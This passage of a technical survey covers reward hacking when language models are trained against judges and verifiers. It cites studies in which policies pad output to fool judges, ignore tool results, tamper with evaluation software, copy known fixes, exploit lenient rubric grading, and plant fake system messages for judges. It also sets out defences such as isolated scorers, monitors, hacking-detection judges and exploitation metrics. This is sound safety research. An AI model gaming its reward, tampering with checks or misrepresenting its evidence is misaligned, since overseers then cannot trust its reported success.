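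*The Verification Horizon* (2026) provides more direct evidence. In it, Alibaba's Qwen team trained a policy to build web pages and compared three judges as the source of reward. Two of the judges used static material such as screenshots and source code, and the policy learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code.

The third judge's verdict depends on how the page behaves. A language model reads the page's structure and plans a series of clicks, scrolls and form entries. A browser carries them out and records what happens, and the judge compares the recording with a checklist. The policy trained with this judge scored higher on test tasks, and its output stayed about the same length. This is one of the few direct comparisons in which grounding a judge reduced exploitation during training, although it tracks only one kind of exploit. The judge still receives the source code.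 It also misses any fault that appears only after an action outside the plan, because the model fixes every action before the first click.

### Running the check

A judge with the right tool may still use it badly. The Qwen team studied this with evaluator agents, language models that inspect a complete software project and can run it. For 104 project-building tasks, the team collected up to four versions of each project from different models and compared the evaluators' scores with the results of the original test suites.

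The evaluators often read the code without running it, or wrote tests too simple to reveal a bug. They tested single functions in projects that didn't start. Some repaired the code before grading it, ran the tests that came with the project instead of writing their own, or excused failures. None of these projects came from a policy trained against the evaluator, but such a policy could learn to exploit any of these habits. Running the project's own tests is probably the most dangerous habit, because the policy would write those tests.

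The team changed the instructions to address one fault at a time. The table shows how often the evaluator picked the best version of a project. It also shows Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the evaluator and the test suites rank every pair of versions the same way and 0 if they disagree as often as they agree.

| Change to the instructions | Best version picked, % | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Run tests as well as reading the code | 57.9 | 0.379 |
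| Test the whole program | 63.9 | 0.420 |
| Leave the code alone and write new tests | 62.4 | 0.440 |
| Read only the parts that matter | 67.4 | 0.473 |
| Follow a long list of prohibitions | 59.6 | 0.471 |

With about 100 tasks, a difference of one or two points comes from only one or two tasks, so the changes from one row to the next are uncertain. The overall rise up to the fourth row is more convincing. The last row is a reason to be wary of adding another rule to the judge's prompt after every new exploit. Even with the best instructions, the evaluator picked the wrong version about a third of the time.

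Searches can go wrong in a similar way. A judge that searches for a claim in the policy's own words may mostly find pages that repeat the claim. Working out the expected answer before seeing the policy's answer, as in *Judges Follow the Reference*, may help here too.

### Reading the result

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a policy exploited the model that reads the evidence. Gaia2 is a Meta benchmark of tasks on a simulated smartphone. Its verifier compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a list of the actions a correct solution needs. A program checks values that must match exactly, such as which email the agent replied to. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, compares free text, such as the body of a message.

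The team used this verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning. Some tasks only ask for information, such as which city most of the user's friends live in. The only action to check in these tasks is the agent's final message. The program can confirm little more than that the agent sent it, so the language model has to judge the content.

On these tasks, the policy learned to fill its message with increasingly complicated code-like text. The judge accepted the message in the printed example, even though it contains no meaningful information. The judge already had the correct message for comparison, so better evidence would not have helped. Froger and colleagues say that the text overwhelmed the judge.

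Their remedy was to add a check on the message's style, using the same check for every task. In later experiments it stopped this exploit and prevented further hacking. They give no rates for the policy before or after the change, so the size of the effect is unclear. The style check is also a language model's judgement, and a policy might eventually find another style that passes it.

A judge also receives the policy's answer in the same input as the judge's instructions, so the policy can imitate those instructions. In Lyu and colleagues' audit, one judge sometimes accepted a fake system message as an answer. Separating the answer from the instructions more clearly in the prompt may help, but an audit should still include answers that contain instructions.

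A judge that reads retrieved pages may accept a false claim because an unreliable page supports it, as the experiment in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* suggests. A policy that chooses its own citations could learn to cite such pages. It could also cite a reputable page that doesn't support the claim, which would fool any judge that only checks whether a citation is present.

A judge can guard against false citations by opening each cited page and comparing it with the claim. To guard against unreliable pages, the developer can choose the judge's sources. The saved web pages used by Chen, Asai and colleagues offered this protection because the policy could not influence which pages the verifier could read. It is unclear how readily a policy would learn to exploit these weaknesses in a judge that searches, because neither Lyu's judges nor the models that believed false search results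 were using search to grade.

### Research agents that ignore their evidence

Some rewards treat a policy's own tool calls as a sign that evidence supports its answer. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, describe how this fails in research agents, which search for information over several steps before answering. The usual reward is

reward = λ × correct format + (1 − λ) × correct answer

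A policy that has memorized the answer can run any search, ignore the results and still receive the full reward. Ma and colleagues call this tool-call hacking. It does no harm on questions the policy can already answer, but on others the policy may present a guess as though its searches had confirmed it.

They look for two signs of it. One is that the policy uses a narrow range of tools, which they measure with

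H = −(sum of pᵢ log pᵢ) / log K

where K is the number of tools and pᵢ is the share of calls that go to tool i. H is 1 if the policy uses every tool equally and 0 if it uses only one. It fell during the training of DeepResearcher, an agent rewarded for format and correct answers. When the team retrained this agent with more tools, 94.6% of its calls were web searches and only 3.2% opened a page to read it.

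The other sign is that changing a tool's output doesn't change the agent's reasoning. When Ma and colleagues replaced tool outputs with the single word "content", DeepResearcher carried on as though it had found the information. This is much better evidence than H, because a policy can rely entirely on one good search engine, or divide its calls evenly among four tools and ignore all the outputs. But they print only one example, and although they say the behaviour was consistent across questions, they don't report how often it happened.

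Their remedy, Proof-of-Use, makes the policy declare what it relies on:

1. Every search result gets an identifier. Before its next step of reasoning, the policy has to say whether the latest results helped and cite the ones that did.
2. A citation reward gives +1 if the format is valid, the citations agree with that statement and the cited identifiers exist. Otherwise it gives −1.
3. A sensitivity reward tests one step in each attempt. If the policy said that the results helped, the training program replaces the cited text with something unrelated and measures how far the policy's probability of saying "yes" falls. A drop from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7.
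4. If the policy said that the results didn't help, the program replaces one of them with invented text on the right subject, and rewards the policy for becoming more likely to say "yes".
5. An answer reward depends at first mainly on whether the cited text supports the answer. As the policy improves, it shifts towards whether the answer is correct.

The final reward is the average of the citation, sensitivity and answer rewards. According to a language-model judge, the policy trained on it averaged 67.4% correct across seven question sets and beat DeepResearcher trained with the same tools, which averaged 60.2%, on all seven. On a score that only counts words shared with the correct answer, its average lead was smaller, at 4.6 points.

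Adding a useless tool also lowered the Proof-of-Use policy's score less than DeepResearcher's. On a set of biomedical questions, the Proof-of-Use policy's score fell from 45.6% to 43.9%, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9% to 31.8%. When its tools returned the word "content", the Proof-of-Use policy marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool.

The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the Proof-of-Use policy first learned from examples written by GPT-5. Those examples alone can't explain the gain, since a policy trained only on them averaged 41.9%. A bigger limitation is that the scores measure correct answers, and a policy can answer more questions correctly without relying more on its sources.

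The rewards also have gaps. A policy can earn the citation reward by citing any identifier from the latest results, whether or not the text supports its next sentence. The sensitivity reward is based on swapping relevant text for irrelevant text, so a policy can earn it just by recognising the subject. Step 4 rewards greater confidence in text that a language model made up, which could encourage a policy to trust any passage that sounds relevant. A stricter test of reliance on the text would be to change one date in a genuine passage and check whether the final answer changes.

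### Combining the findings into a score

Averaging rewards lets a policy offset a failure on one check by doing well on another. Suppose the answer reward in Proof-of-Use depends only on correctness, and the sensitivity reward is zero. A policy that answers correctly without using any tool gets (0 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.33. A policy with flawless citations and a wrong answer gets the same reward, (1 + 0 + 0)/3.

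Multiplying the parts removes this trade. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, do so in a benchmark of long software projects, some of which ask an agent to make existing code faster:

reward = c × v

Here c is 1 if the program's outputs are still correct and 0 otherwise, and v is 1 if the speed-up exceeds that of a reference solution. Fast code with wrong outputs therefore receives no reward. A policy that rarely passes both checks would have little to learn from during training, so a developer might start with easier speed targets while keeping the correctness requirement.

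How a verifier combines its findings also affects its accuracy. Froger and colleagues compared their verifier with a simpler one on 450 runs that people had labelled as successes or failures. Their verifier applies each criterion separately, and a program accepts the run only if every required action passes. The simpler one puts all the actions and criteria into a single prompt to the same language model, which returns a verdict.

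| Verifier | Agreement with people, % | Accepted runs that were successes, % | Successes accepted, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks, combined by a program | 98 | 99 | 95 |
| One prompt for everything | 72 | 53 | 83 |

Almost half of the runs that the simpler verifier accepted were failures. The labelled runs came from agents built on a range of models, not from a policy trained against the verifier, so the table measures accuracy but not how well a verifier resists such a policy.

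### Isolating the scorer

A policy that can run code may also tamper with the scorer or look up the answers, which isolation can prevent. Zeng and colleagues treat every program an agent submits as potentially hostile:

1. The verifier copies the agent's work into a separate container, a sealed environment for running software, and rebuilds the program from its source code. This discards any ready-made program file that the agent left behind.
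2. It runs the program under an account that can't read the expected outputs or change the score.
3. It stops all the agent's processes before it calculates the reward.
4. It uses mostly hidden tests. When it measures speed, it varies the inputs so that the program can't reuse stored answers.

The benchmark's developers came up with many of these protections by attacking their own early verifiers. A program that could read the expected outputs passed 62 of 133 tests in one task. Another program, which stored its answers to repeated inputs, appeared to make a function 194 times faster, while the reference solution made it 38 times faster. The finished verifiers block both attacks. Because the developers were looking for these weaknesses, the results show how much a policy could gain from them but don't measure how likely a policy is to discover them.

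The policy's environment needs similar care, because it may contain the solution. Many coding tasks come from bugs that programmers have already fixed, and a project's history can include the fix. The Qwen team removed all changes made after the date of each task and cut off network access unless the task needed it.

Isolation keeps the policy away from the scorer and the answers, but it doesn't change how the scorer judges outputs. Gaia2's judge would have accepted the same code-like message even if the policy had been isolated.

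### Exploits that remain after hardening

After taking these precautions, the Qwen team reviewed what its policy did during training. The policy retrieved material containing a solution in 4.3% of attempts, and 72.3% of those passed the tests, compared with 60.0% of all attempts. It tampered with the evaluation software in another 8.3% of attempts, but only 41.5% of those passed.

The team interprets the low pass rate for tampering as a sign that the precautions removed most of its advantage. That may be right, but the pass rate could also be low, even if tampering helped, because the policy might tamper mainly when it is stuck on a hard task.

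Better tests would not catch a copied solution, because the copied code may be correct. The team therefore added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt, including commands, network requests and edited files. It checks for a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original fix, and lowers the reward when it finds one. Periodically during training, a reviewing agent inspects recent attempts and adds recurring new tricks to the list.

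The table compares policies trained with and without the monitor. Results are averages over three benchmarks of software bugs, and the first row is the sum of the two below it.

| Outcome, % of attempts | Tests alone | Tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8 | 61.1 |
| Passed with no suspicious behaviour | 40.2 | 60.5 |
| Passed with suspicious behaviour | 28.6 | 0.6 |
| Any suspicious behaviour, passed or not | 37.8 | 1.3 |

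A developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the policy trained without the monitor, although more than 40% of its successes were suspicious. Near the end of that policy's training, the pass rate could stay high while the rate of clean successes fell sharply.

The 20-point rise in clean successes probably overstates how much better the monitored policy is at fixing bugs. The other policy might have solved some of the same tasks without cheating if it hadn't looked for a shortcut. The same monitor also supplied the training penalty and counted the suspicious attempts, so a policy that had learned to cheat in ways the monitor missed would look clean. An independent reviewer would have to read some of the clean successes to rule this out.

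*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as policies become more capable, so developers have to keep improving the verifier alongside the policy. It argues in part that no verifier captures everything a user wants, and that training widens the gap by rewarding whatever the verifier misses. The decline in the unmonitored run supports this for one policy over one training run, but the team doesn't compare weaker and stronger policies on the same verifier. The team says a stronger policy may discover exploits that an initial review missed, and its updated list of exploit patterns allows for this, but it doesn't count how many new exploits appeared as the policy improved.

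The paper also cites Rice's theorem, a result in computing theory which implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program behaves as required. The theorem doesn't rule out a reliable checker for a particular task, such as the decimal sums in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

The case against relying on a single reward is stronger for coding agents. Tests of the finished code don't check how the policy obtained it, and monitoring the policy's behaviour isn't enough to tell whether the code works. For web pages, neither method checks how the page looks or how well it works for users. However, the team studied different rewards on different kinds of task, so it didn't show that every coding task needs all of them. Good hidden tests may be enough for a small programming exercise with a complete specification and a sealed environment.

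## Measuring exploitation during training

Sealed environments and hidden tests stop the exploits a developer has thought of. The developer can notice the others during training only by scoring the policy's answers with something other than the training reward.

### Why the reward and the KL divergence aren't enough

The training reward can overstate or understate a policy's true performance. When Arunkumar and colleagues rewarded explanations for being sufficient, the reward ended near its maximum while the true score fell. In another run, the verifier used an outdated copy of the software gate that lacked one rule. The training reward ended at 0.62, but the policy's true score on new gates was 0.875, about as good as with the exact reward. A developer choosing between these two runs by training reward would have kept the worse policy.

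The KL divergence from the starting model grows whether the policy is learning to solve problems or to exploit the reward model, so it does not distinguish between them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton could locate the peak in true quality only because they had the gold score.

### A second score

A developer can set up four things before training starts:

1. A reference reward. Judges from other model families score the policy's answers with the same instructions or rubric as the training judge. Their scores never enter the training reward.
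2. Fixed evaluation prompts. A few hundred prompts from outside the training set stay the same throughout, so that a change in score comes from the policy and not from easier questions.
3. Regular checkpoints. Every 25 or 50 steps, a program saves the policy, and both the training judge and the reference judges score its answers.
4. A stopping rule. For example, training stops when the reference reward has failed to beat its best value at three checkpoints in a row, and the developer keeps the best checkpoint.

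Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of verifiers for robots, propose a figure to summarise the result:

share of the gain that transfers = rise in the reference reward ÷ rise in the training reward

If the training reward rises from 0.40 to 0.80 and the reference reward from 0.30 to 0.40, the share is 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. A negative share means the reference reward fell while the training reward rose. The share is unstable when the training reward has hardly moved, so Wan and colleagues recommend reporting both rises as well. A stricter reference can lower the share without hacking, because a real improvement may be too small to meet its standard.

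The reference judges need checking too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose developers tuned its prompt on a subset of 15 examples until it matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 code repositories, the same prompt matched them 51.9% of the time. A judge should therefore be checked against human labels on answers that were not used to tune it. Wan and colleagues suggest labelling answers from both the first and the last checkpoint, because a judge that is accurate on ordinary answers may be less accurate on those that training has produced.

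A single combined score can also hide the damage. Arunkumar and colleagues took the policy that had learned to pad its explanations and tested it on real access-control rules. The policy had the highest combined score of any they tried, 0.779, because it cited nearly every feature and so reached a recall of 0.965. Its precision, 0.702, tied for the lowest.

### The exploitation rate

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked a reference reward through four training runs at Scale AI. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric.

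Two runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and two used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Both judges had only the question, the answer and the rubric, with no tools, so the study measures the effect of better judgement rather than of outside evidence. The reference was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which gave credit for a criterion only if all three accepted it.

Every 25 steps, the team scored answers to 300 fixed test prompts per subject and calculated

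exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks it as met at the current checkpoint but didn't at the previous one. If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight, and all three panel members reject the same four, the exploitation rate is 40%. A criterion doesn't count as exploited if at least one panel member accepts it.

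| Subject and training judge | Agreement with the panel before training, % | Exploitation rate, % | Growth in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | 83 | rose from 39 to 65 | 4.1 times |
| Science, weak | 76 | rose from 63 to 75 | 2.4 times |
| Medicine, strong | 92 | stayed at 15–21 | 2.8 times |
| Science, strong | 92 | stayed at 19–28 | 1.6 times |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept climbing while the reference reward levelled off. In medicine, the reference reward rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450. The decline was uneven, so a stopping rule shouldn't react to a single low score. With the strong judge, the two rewards rose together. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters reached higher reference rewards under the weak judge, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

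Results on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, support the panel's verdict. The weak-judge policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the drop as losing 25% of the gain, though their own scores give 19%. The strong-judge policy reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that score.

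The exploitation rate is harder to interpret than the reference reward. A policy's answers vary between checkpoints, so the judge will newly credit some criteria even after real learning has stopped, and a larger share of those new credits may be errors. Part of the rise from 39% to 65% could therefore come from real gains running out rather than from the policy exploiting the judge more often.

The results also depend on the panel's accuracy. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical experts using macro-F1, which averages a judge's accuracy on passes and on fails. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. By this measure the strong judge was as good as the panel, so some of its 15–21% may be ordinary disagreement. The experts had labelled answers from GPT-4 models, so the comparison doesn't show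 how well the panel grades answers from a policy that has learned to exploit a judge. Each combination of judge and subject also had only one training run.

### How the judges went wrong

The judge wrongly credited 53,447 criteria across the four runs. GPT-5.4 explained why the judge had failed in each case, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three groups. The table shows how a judge might wrongly credit a medical criterion that requires the answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

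| Failure | Example | Share of cases, % |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting part of a compound criterion | The answer mentions the rise in plasma but not the dilution | 36.0 |
| Treating something implied as stated | The answer never mentions plasma, but the judge infers it from a remark about anaemia | 34.6 |
| Matching too loosely | The answer discusses blood changes in pregnancy in general | 29.4 |

The most common error in the first group was accepting one of two required elements, which accounted for 32.9% of all cases. The grading prompt already included an instruction to fail a criterion if any part was missing, so the instruction alone did not prevent this error. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each error type were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the failures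 come from rubric grading in general rather than from one model's blind spots. The similar proportions may also partly result from how the cases were classified, since the same two models classified all of them.

Tools would probably have prevented few of these errors. The judge had to decide whether the answer contained a particular statement, and it already had all the evidence it needed. A program could count the items in a list, but the judge accepted a list that was too short in only about 3% of cases.

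### A signal from the policy itself

Scoring every criterion with three large models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore tested a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge:

1. The policy writes ten answers to each evaluation prompt with the rubric included in its instructions.
2. The same policy calculates how probable those answers are with the rubric and without it.
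3. The gap is the log-probability without the rubric minus the log-probability with it, averaged over the tokens in the answers.

If the policy gives an average token a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is log 0.4 − log 0.5, or about −0.22. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's ordinary answers become more like those it produces when given the rubric.

In all four runs, the gap correlated with the reference reward at between 0.91 and 0.97. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the reference reward, whereas the training reward peaked at or near the end of every run. The gap is therefore a useful signal for when to stop training. Answer length doesn't seem to explain the result, because answers grew most in the weak-judge runs, where the gap stopped closing.

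The comparison works only if the policy can write good answers when it sees the rubric. These policies could do so. In medicine, the panel gave answers written with the rubric scores between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, about twice what it gave answers written without it. The comparison also treats the rubric as the target, so the gap can't reveal that the rubric is incomplete.

### When the rubric leaves something out

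To test the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from before and after training, with and without the rubric. For the medical policy trained with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% without it. The table shows the average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

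| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and less than 9% was on criteria that rewarded it for avoiding errors or other faults. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This resembles the padding in Meta's factuality experiments, since a policy can earn credit for each extra point it mentions and loses little for false or irrelevant ones. The evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain a policy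 with more balanced rubrics.

A stronger judge reduced the loss in quality but did not prevent it. In a comparison of all four runs, which seems to be based on GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even the science policy trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of comparisons with its starting model. The self-internalization gap kept closing in both strong-judge runs, so a developer who relied on it would have had no warning of the decline.

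The size of the reversal depends partly on the instructions. The prompt without the rubric instructed the panel to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Many readers would agree with that instruction, but it works against the long answers that the rubric encouraged. The panel also rated factual correctness without looking anything up. On HealthBench prompts, the same policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

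Giving the training judge a search engine would not have closed this gap by itself. Criteria for the answer's correctness made up just 3.6% of the weight, so the judge would rarely have had a reason to search. The developer would first have to add a penalty for false claims, which the judge could then use search to apply.

### Judges that look for hacking

A developer can infer from a fall in the reference reward that something is wrong, but not what the policy is doing. Some developers therefore use additional judges to inspect successful answers for signs of cheating. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes several such judges. Beam, a language model with 501 billion parameters, made more than 100 million attempts at tasks during a four-week reinforcement learning run, far too many for people to read.

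In Beam's software tasks, the tests run in a separate environment from the policy's. When a submission passes them, a judge reads the submitted code and the verifier. If the judge classifies the submission as a successful hack, the reward becomes zero.

Other judges look at groups of attempts to find faults in the tasks. Reward-integrity judges look for solutions that exploit gaps in the tests, and for hidden tests that require something the task never mentioned. Task-health judges examine groups in which every attempt failed, in case the task is broken. When new hacks appeared during training, Reflection AI removed some tasks. Unlike patching the judge, this removed the prompts on which the exploit worked.

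Reflection AI's description of these judges doesn't include their error rates. A judge that can set the reward to zero is in effect a second verifier, and it can have blind spots too. It can miss a kind of hack, leaving the policy's reward in place, or flag honest work and take away the reward for a right answer. Reflection AI found that another of its judges, which graded science answers, sometimes gave the same answer different rewards, and removed the questions that the judge couldn't grade reliably.

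It is also hard to say where hacking begins. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) includes a prompt for a judge to rate hacking from 0 to 10, where 10 means the answer makes no genuine attempt at the task. A developer has to choose a cut-off to turn the rating into a penalty. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), judges agreed more about which attempts were the most suspicious than about how to categorise each attempt. Their ratings may therefore be more dependable for choosing which attempts a person should read than for cancelling rewards automatically.

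*BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found much closer agreement. A third judge gave the same yes-or-no label as GPT-5.4 on 96.4% of runs and as Claude Opus 4.6 on 93.5%. The paper also found no significant sign that GPT-5.4 or Claude was more lenient towards models from its own family. However, planted shortcuts are probably easier to recognise than new ones, and judges that agree can still miss the same shortcut.

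Inspecting only successful attempts also undercounts hacking. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming, includes cases in which a model tried to cheat and still failed the visible tests. These attempts earn no reward, so they matter less for training, but they show which hacks a policy is trying and might soon succeed at. Failing held-out tests doesn't prove that a model cheated, since some honest solutions in the benchmark failed them too.

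### Separating tools from everything else

None of these measurements shows whether tools make a judge harder to exploit. Testing that requires training policies against the same judge with its tools switched on and off. The judge should answer the same question in both cases, because Chen, Asai and colleagues' comparison changed the criterion along with the evidence. The form of the score also needs to vary separately, since their binary reward resisted exploitation better than a graded one based on the same documents. This gives four versions of the reward:

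| | Yes-or-no verdict | Score from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools off | Does the answer contain a factual error? The judge decides from memory | How confident is the judge, from memory, that the answer has no error? |
| Tools on | The same question, with retrieved documents | The same rating, with retrieved documents |

Comparing the rows shows the effect of tools, and comparing the columns shows the effect of the score. If exploitation is equally rare in both cells on the left, the yes-or-no verdict is the reason. If tools reduce exploitation only on the right, they may mainly be compensating for a score that is easy to inflate.

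The policies should start from the same model and train on the same prompts. The developer should also compare them at equal KL divergence from that model, since even with the same penalty strength β, one reward may move the policy further than another. The judge without tools should have as much room to reason as the judge with them, or the experiment will partly measure the benefit of longer reasoning. A further control could give the judge unrelated documents, to test whether it benefits from relevant content or just from a longer input.

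The reference has to be independent of all four rewards. If it used the same search index as the training judge, a misleading page could cause both to make the same error, and the version with tools would look safer than it is. Reference judges could search other sources, and people could check a sample of claims from the first and last checkpoints. An exposure audit of each version, like the one by Lyu and colleagues, would suggest which exploits to watch for. Each cell would need several runs, since the damage from a single faulty verifier varied severalfold between Arunkumar and colleagues' repeat runs.

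No published study seems to have made this full comparison. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained policies with both rewards in the bottom row, but neither in the top row.

*VerIF* (2025) reports an experiment that comes close to switching off a judge's tools. It trained a model to follow instructions, using Python programs to check the constraints that code can verify and a language model judge to check the rest. In one variant, the judge checked every constraint, and the training reward rose higher than with the programs, "possibly because the LLM verifier is easier to fit or hack". The programs may have prevented some exploitation, or the judge may have been more lenient and given the same answers higher rewards. Comparing training rewards can't separate these explanations. The experiment also doesn't compare the same judge with and without tools, because the programs replaced the judge on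 some constraints instead of giving it evidence.

The experiments with Agent World Model and those by Feng and colleagues also compared rewards with and without programs, but they measured task performance, not exploitation. The Qwen team did track one exploit, in which the model wrote longer and longer code for web pages. But the judge that prevented it used a recording and a checklist as well as a browser, so the browser may be only partly responsible.
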